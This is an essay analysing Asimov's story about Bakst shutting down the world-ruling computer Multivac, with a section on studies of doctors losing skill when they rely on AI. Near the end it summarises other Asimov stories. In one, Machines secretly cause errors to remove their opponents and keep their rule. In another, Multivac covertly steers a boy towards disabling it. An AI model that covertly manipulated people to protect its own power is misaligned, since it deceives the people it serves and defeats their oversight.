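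The largest gap is that Multivac has redesigned itself for generations and still has a weak point that it knows about. This would make sense if Bakst's theorem were true, because every new design would have a fatal point somewhere and Multivac could only guard it. But the theorem is false, so Multivac could have removed the danger with extra links and enough spare capacity. Human engineers often leave such weaknesses in place because capacity costs money, but Multivac has fifty million robots and could have built a second junction to take over if the one in Denver failed.

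## Why does no one answer Bakst at the end?

Asimov gives no reason for the silence. He tells the story from Bakst's point of view, so readers see the fourteen faces but never learn what the people are thinking. A summary on the Asimov fan wiki describes their stares as "silent, uncertain", but in the text only Bakst sounds uncertain.

### What the silence could mean

The simplest explanation is that they are in shock. Asimov writes that each member of the Congress "seemed to be stupefied" by what had happened. Minutes earlier they were trying Bakst for betraying mankind, and now they must accept that he has been working for their cause for years and that the ruler of the world is gone. In the Creative Computing reprint, the last word any of them speaks is an impatient "Well?", before Bakst has touched anything.

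If Bakst's listeners are only stunned, their silence will soon end, and it doesn't reveal whether they are glad or sorry. But Bakst speaks to them three times after the shutdown, and the silence grows heavier. Asimov could easily have had someone cheer, so he seems to want readers to suspect that something besides surprise is keeping the listeners quiet.

They may have realized too late what they have lost, as readers commonly suspect, since Multivac gave them comfort, safety and the only courts they had. But Noreen had thought about losing it and believed that people could manage. The Congress also had some warning, because Bakst explained his plan as he walked. Everyone had an outlet within reach, so any of the fourteen could have tried to raise the alarm, but none did, and none told Bakst to stop. This is only weak evidence that they didn't want Multivac saved, because they had little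 time and may not have believed him.

A harsher suspicion is that they liked talking about freedom but never wanted it. An undated student post on Macaulay ePortfolios suggests that they either never wanted to be free or never believed they could be. Only the first would make them hypocrites. People who had sincerely supported a cause they thought hopeless might also be speechless if it suddenly succeeded.

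Bakst dismisses the members of the Congress as mere talkers, which supports the charge of hypocrisy. Because talk was safe, they never had to find out whether they meant it. *Robots in Literature and in Life* (Graziano, 1978) describes a similar taunt in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), where the leader of the robots complains that humans can only talk. But Bakst is not a fair judge of people who have shunned him. Noreen ended their relationship after five happy years because of his evidence against Hines, which suggests that she, at least, meant what she said.

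Shock is the best-supported explanation, perhaps mixed with the disbelief of people who never expected to win. Regret and hypocrisy are both possible, but they depend on thoughts Asimov leaves out. Asimov does show Bakst losing confidence. Bakst first says he has given "us" freedom, then tells the others that "you" have it, and finally asks, for the first time, whether they want it.

### Deciding for five million people

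Bakst ends the government of five million people without consulting them. He doesn't ask the Congress for approval either, though it could not have given him much authority, since it appointed itself and has one member for every 357,000 people. He has a few minutes to speak freely while Multivac is too busy to listen, and he uses them to explain his plan.

Bakst has a reasonable defence for acting without the others' approval. Multivac would hardly have tolerated a public debate about a workable plan. The plan also depended on Multivac's trust, and telling even a few friends might have ruined it, so he could not seek approval in advance.

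He also had some reason to think many people were unhappy with Multivac. In the interview, Multivac asks why "so many human beings" fail to understand that it acts for their good. It keeps track of everything, so its impression is better evidence than the Congress's. Still, "so many" may be well short of a majority, and people can resent a government without wanting someone to destroy it overnight.

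Bakst can also argue that waiting might have removed the choice forever. If the breeding project had succeeded, Multivac's rule would have been permanent, whereas the shutdown leaves people who can disagree about what to do next. Bakst says that nobody can rebuild Multivac, but it grew out of simpler computers. In the interview he mentions trying his gene problem on computers at home. If those machines can work without Multivac, people might eventually build another.

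The weakness of this argument is that Bakst himself gave Multivac the breeding idea. He cannot justify the shutdown by a danger he created, unless Multivac would have had the idea anyway. That is plausible, because Multivac was already puzzling over people's resistance, but Bakst risked everyone's future on a guess.

Nobody in the story tries a gentler remedy. Noreen says that people need the stimulation of running things and will die without it. If she is right, Multivac should care, since it exists to serve the species. The Congress could have asked it to hand over a few farms or mines as a trial. If it had refused, Bakst and the Congress would have had a better case against it.

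Bakst may also wrong Multivac. He says that "only with trust is there the possibility of betrayal", and he doesn't deny that he betrayed it. Graziano asks whether humans control machines because they can always pull the plug, and observes that the equivalent between humans would be annihilating an enemy. If Multivac has feelings, as the laugh it may have held back would suggest, Bakst kills someone who trusted him; otherwise he only switches off a dangerous machine. The story leaves this open too, and none of its characters raises the question.

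Bakst briefly does what he objects to in Multivac, deciding what is good for everyone without having to answer to them. Unlike Multivac, he keeps no power afterwards, so it is hard to call him a tyrant, but that doesn't help anyone who would have voted against him. I think he had good reason to act in secret, but much less reason to be certain he was right.

### Could people take over again?

The robots that keep working after the shutdown are relevant to Noreen's claim that people can manage without Multivac. When asked how well people would run things, she answers, "Well enough. Better, with practice." There are ten robots for every person. If the robots keep working without Multivac and will take orders from people, people could learn to run things without much hardship. The images of the Congress also remain in front of Bakst, so at least some of the communications system still works.

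The robots may only be finishing their last instructions, however. Multivac kept them in order, and Asimov never shows one choosing its next task or obeying a human being. Their gardening for a few more seconds doesn't guarantee that they will keep working long enough to produce a harvest.

Bakst understands Multivac's worldwide network better than anyone, yet when he sees ten robots in a field, he can only suppose that they are maintaining the ecology. He doesn't know the details because Multivac does. If the Congress is equally ignorant, it will have to learn how the world works while keeping it running.

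Researchers have begun to measure whether people lose skills when they rely on AI. One of the clearest examples comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the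 odds of finding one were about 31% lower.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can affect how many growths they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Yuichi Mori, one of the study's authors, told *Scientific American* that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

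Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% during its use and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and after adjustment the rates before and after AI use were not significantly different.

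The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. That would be mildly encouraging for Noreen, since Multivac is gone for good. Sánchez (2026) reviews the wider medical evidence in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concludes that it does not establish how large or lasting such harm is.

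Even a firm result about colonoscopy would be weak evidence about running a world. These doctors had learned their skill before they used the AI, and they still had hospitals and colleagues. Most of Multivac's subjects have presumably never farmed or mined, so they have no old skill to recover. They would also need many skills at once, and a failure in one area could cause failures in others, as when a power cut stops the water pumps.

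The hardest task may be political, because with Multivac gone, five million scattered people have to agree on who will make the laws and judge cases. Noreen may be right that they can learn, but much depends on whether the robots keep working long enough.

### Asimov's other machines

Asimov had already written about benevolent machines in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), where they stay in charge. It is the last story in *I, Robot* (1950), a collection framed as an interview with Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology who is retiring after fifty years of watching human progress. Four great Machines run the world's economy, and when small errors appear, the world's chief official suspects sabotage. Calvin concludes that the Machines are making the errors deliberately, to move their opponents out of influential jobs while doing as little harm as possible. She welcomes this because she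 believes the Machines know better than people what is good for humanity.

Small faults are the clue in both stories. In the 1950 story they show that the Machines are quietly defending their rule, while in the 1975 story they show that Multivac is neglecting its own. Opponents fare similarly in both, as Hines also loses his work and little else. Together, the stories suggest that Asimov could see machine rule as either a happy ending or a prison.

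In *All the Troubles of the World* (1958), a different Multivac has virtually wiped out crime by predicting it. This Multivac secretly guides a boy towards a lever that would disable it for months. Officials stop him just in time. When one of them asks the machine what it wants most, it answers that it wants to die.

Nothing in the 1975 text supports the idea that Multivac lets Bakst succeed, though a reader who knows that story might wonder about it. The idea would explain why Multivac left a weak point in its network and trusted the one man who understood it. But this Multivac is growing more aware of its own worth, and it gives no sign of being tired of life.

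Asimov's essays show sympathy for both sides. "And It Will Serve Us Right", which he wrote for a 1969 issue of *Psychology Today* about man and machines, opens with parents and teachers who fear that their children or pupils will outshine them. He admits that he would not enjoy being remembered only as the father of a greater writer, and says it is painful to have "your own proud light go pale and sickly". The Congress's resentment may include some of this wounded pride. Destroying Multivac would remove the rival without giving people any achievements of their own.

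Asimov came closer to the problem of the ending in "Unity", a 1985 essay about why states combine and break apart (in Asimov (1987), *On the Past, Present & Future*). He argues that empires usually bring prosperity and security, but their subjects come to take both for granted, idealise the independence they once had, and eventually rebel. He gives the example of the empire that Sargon founded in Mesopotamia around 2300 BC, which broke up within a century.

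This fits the view that the Congress has undervalued what Multivac gave it. But Asimov's main objection to independence is that small, free states fight one another, and Multivac's subjects have no states or armies. He also hopes for a union that people join by choice, and offers the early United States as an example. He writes of the contest between unity and freedom that "the decision has never yet swung clearly to one side or the other".

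The same book contains "Should We Fear the Computer?" and "Work Changes Its Meaning", so Asimov was still interested in these subjects a decade after the story. None of this settles why no one answers Bakst, and in his preface Asimov promises only to raise the question of man versus machine.

### Reception

Asimov recalled in *The Bicentennial Man and Other Stories* that, in the few weeks after the story appeared, more people told him they had read it than had done so for any of his other stories. The newspaper's large readership probably explains much of this, and the people who had read the story did not necessarily admire it.

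The fan site Asimov Reviews calls it a minor Multivac story "of little interest" and says the twist at the end doesn't help much. That complaint is fair if the twist is Bakst's secret loyalty, which an attentive reader can guess, but it applies less to his final question, which changes how one sees everything he has done.

A student's post on Macaulay ePortfolios focuses more on surveillance. It compares Multivac's reach with the internet's and mentions people who tape over their laptop cameras. It also compares the Congress with people who complain about technology but would be lost without it.

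Critics have written more about Multivac as a recurring idea than about this story. Patricia Warrick discussed Asimov's computers in *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* (1980), and Aaron Jaffe's *Spoiler Alert* describes Multivac as both an "oracle" and a "nanny". Writers on AI safety use similar labels for a system that only answers questions and one that watches over humanity. They seem to have made little use of this story, and when they discuss Asimov, they usually cite the Three Laws of Robotics, his fictional rules for robot behaviour.
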